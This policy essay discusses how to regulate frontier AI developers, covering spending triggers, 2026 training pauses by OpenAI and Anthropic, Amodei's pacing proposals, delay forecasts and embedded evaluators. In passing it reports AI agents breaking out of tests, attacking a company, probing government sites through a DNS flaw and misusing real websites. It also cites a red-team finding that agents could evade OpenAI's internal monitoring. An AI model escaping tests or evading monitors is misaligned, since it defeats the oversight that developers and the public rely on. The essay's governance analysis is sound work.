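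This is the best argument for measures on developers. It supports placing duties on a company's research as well as its products, without dissolving or nationalising the company.

### A law triggered by spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place such duties on any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could pick another amount or count only spending on compute.

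The case for governing developers starts with the weaknesses of thresholds based on a model's training compute. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Caputo found the same outdated assumption, that bigger pre-training runs drive progress, in nearly every major AI regulation.

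Training compute is also getting harder to define. Should a developer count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or the part of a run that crashed and had to restart? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of its inference count as training? Two American states could answer differently, so a model could be covered by law in one but not the other. Developers would prefer whichever answers kept them under the compute threshold.

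A law could instead apply to models with dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive people. But this would give developers a good reason not to look for deception, because finding it would subject them to the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that rules on use burden a huge number of people who can do little about the worst dangers. Under Texas's HB 1709, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. A bank that uses a model has hardly any way to find out whether training made the model deceptive.

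This is true of HB 1709 but not of every rule on use. California's freeway restriction affected one company, and DNA suppliers can screen orders without understanding any AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use are justified, but they don't want to rely on them for the most advanced AI.

A law aimed at the company can cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur, quietly abolish its internal safety committee, or fail to protect a research secret that would let a foreign rival build its own powerful system. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable agent with little knowledge of biological weapons were paired with a weaker model with a lot.

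Reporting would also be simpler. Developers constantly retrain and combine models, so it is hard to define when a "new" one exists and a report is due. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or running.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as companies, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products it approves one at a time. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison works well for hosted models. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because nothing its developer does after publication changes the copies people already have.

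The proposal specifies who would have to comply but leaves open what their duties would be. These could range from publishing safety information to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, so how much safer anyone would be depends on the rest of the law.

California's SB 53 already combines a test of the model with a test of the developer. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a risk that rules on deployed systems miss. A spending test would cover a company that spends billions on research and sells nothing, which the revenue test exempts.

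### Small developers, foreign developers and published weights

Ball and Ramakrishnan set their threshold to exempt small developers. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier and want officials to concentrate on those. A large company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and such a split would be conspicuous in such a small industry.

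Falling costs are a bigger problem. On the estimates used earlier for chip thresholds, the computing cost of a given ability drops to about a quarter each year. If an ability takes $2 billion of computing to reach today, another developer could reach it next year for:

$2 billion × 0.24 = $480 million

That is less than half the illustrative trigger. (Salaries don't fall at the same rate, so total research spending would decline more slowly.) The law would still cover the first company to get there, but soon it would not cover the companies that followed.

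Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the leading ones become dangerous, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They also warn that strict rules on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help.

Foreign developers are even harder to govern. Congress could write a law that applied to Moonshot or Z.ai if they did business in the United States, but American inspectors can't enter an office in Beijing, and Americans can download Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Moonshot has no American customers.

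When a developer publishes a model's weights, duties on the developer work only until publication, so they have to cover earlier steps such as filtering the training data and testing the finished model.

A rule that applies only to developers who spend above a set amount is suited to dangers inside a few rich companies, such as theft, sabotage and models escaping during tests. It does little to stop a criminal running GLM-5.3.

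### What experts prefer

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before deployment, and assessing risks before deployment. In each of four risk areas, more than 60% of the experts agreed these would be effective. More than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures.

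All three act mainly on developers. An older survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), had a similar result. Of its 51 respondents, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment and let outsiders audit their models.

Both surveys record opinions, and neither measured whether an audit had ever prevented harm. Neither was a neutral comparison between governing developers and governing everything else, because Uuk and colleagues took their 27 measures from the literature on general-purpose models, and the 2023 survey asked only about what developers should do.

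The respondents also answered before July 2026, when an AI agent first broke out of a test and attacked another company. An assessment "before deployment" would not have helped then, because OpenAI had no plans to deploy the main model involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes that the law require an assessment whenever a company starts training a leading model or using one internally.

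### OpenAI's pauses

The developer decides whether to build the next model, and in 2026 two developers delayed that work. OpenAI was the first. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

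On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development at that level until it had suitable safeguards. No law required the disclosure, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had volunteered it.

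The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to monitor more of its training. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it watches. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June, by contrast, staff had traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

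The new controls soon failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. Experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, with the internet blocked. A pause lets a developer fix only the flaws it knows about, and OpenAI evidently didn't know about this one in August.

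Anthropic did not match the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That confidence now looks misplaced, because in October Anthropic had to cut off internet access for all its internal tests after finding that Claude had misused real websites.

### Amodei's two essays

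In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) had come round to the view that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he worried that this could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

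Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan calls for outside evaluators to work inside each company, developers in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 with an outline for legislation. Its most novel element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones.

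Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). The delay got the most attention. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei defending six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

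### Why six weeks might buy two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, was much less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The figure comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Better AI helps researchers find better methods, which produce better AI. The forecasters use the model to compare when certain abilities arrive with and without a given measure. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the results spread over a wide range, and the published figure is the middle of that range.

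The delay buys so little because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its research goes on. Its staff still have their current models, and whatever they discover in December will improve the run that starts in January. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks sooner. A rough calculation shows how small the forecasters expect that loss to be:

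2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 6%

In effect, they expect the delay to reduce progress over those six weeks by about 6%. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they delay the use of every new model in research, not just one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people.

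| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Even the longer wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock attribute this to researchers continuing to use the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland based the estimates for the longer wait on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

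The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on one forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. If AI helps research less than that model assumes, the dates and the delays would all change. The figure of two to three days also understates the value of what Anthropic did. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, that work protects the next AI model however soon dangerous abilities arrive.

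Competition limits how much one company can delay AI progress by pausing, even if it stops all its research. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest rival by two months and stops for six. The rival reaches Anthropic's old position after two months and keeps going, so the pause delays progress by two months at most. Amodei puts Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind, which similarly limits the delay the United States could achieve by stopping alone.

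### Slow down or stop?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. If AI were to escape human control after six more generations of Claude, he reasons, six such waits would postpone the catastrophe by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

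Amodei had already argued that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits, especially in medicine. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland takes a position between these two. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone can't be enough.

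The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, a firm rule on American companies could provide much of that time. If the work takes ten years, everything Anthropic has offered is nearly irrelevant, and Häggström's unconditional halt would also fail unless other developers followed. His best hope is that a dramatic gesture by a leading company would persuade them to follow. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it, and OpenAI's pause in August did not persuade Anthropic.

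*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind Amodei's essays, which is to start a "race to the top" in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which pushes everyone else to hurry, and that its idea of good practice is still badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

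### Agreeing to slow down

Many people in the AI industry would like someone to coordinate a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such tool in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Loss falls as models improve, so each developer would promise not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own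 loss figures, which companies rarely share. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a developer could respect the limit and still train its model to be much better at hacking.

Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back a better product could well be one. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

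A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's big carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety could likewise use the agreement to protect their profits.

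Plaintiffs have already brought an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. They have to prove the agreement existed, because companies may lawfully make similar decisions separately. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's delay three months later would be weak evidence by themselves. Kaplan, perhaps with this law in mind, describes Pachocki's limits as something developers could adopt individually.

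A government can remove the problem by imposing the slowdown itself. If Congress required a 60-day wait, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to agree on anything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours combining joint action by developers with government measures. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait than Amodei's. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

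The group thinks the US government could require pacing almost immediately. Readers of its proposal doubted this because no American statute expressly lets an agency limit AI research. One estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, but another pointed out that Congress has acted much faster in emergencies. The Fable 5 order also shows that officials may act first and leave the courts to decide whether they had the power.

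### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't check whether a developer is keeping a promise about unreleased models unless the developer gives them access. Amodei's precedent for this access is banking, where government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

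Inspections like these can reveal what a company's own announcements leave out. In August OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on its riskiest work, including reinforcement learning runs for leading models. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, then spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, as of July 21. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the testing began, and that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways. The two accounts may concern different tools, but OpenAI's account alone would have given readers too much confidence in its monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

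Evaluators depend on the company's permission for access. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then restrict access once an audit threatens a training run. A bank can't do that, because its examiners have a legal right of access. Amodei wants Congress to give AI evaluators a similar right and to let the government block any model that poses an unacceptable risk, even one for internal use. Lifland supports both measures. He expects bitter arguments over which risks are unacceptable, because the science of measuring them is so immature, but he would still rather have the government decide than the company that wants to train the model.

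Amodei would also let states pass stricter safety laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic, agrees on both points. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful even where no rule applies, but its force depends on a victim being willing to sue and the company being able to pay. Neither would be certain after a catastrophe, so developers need legal duties that apply before one happens.
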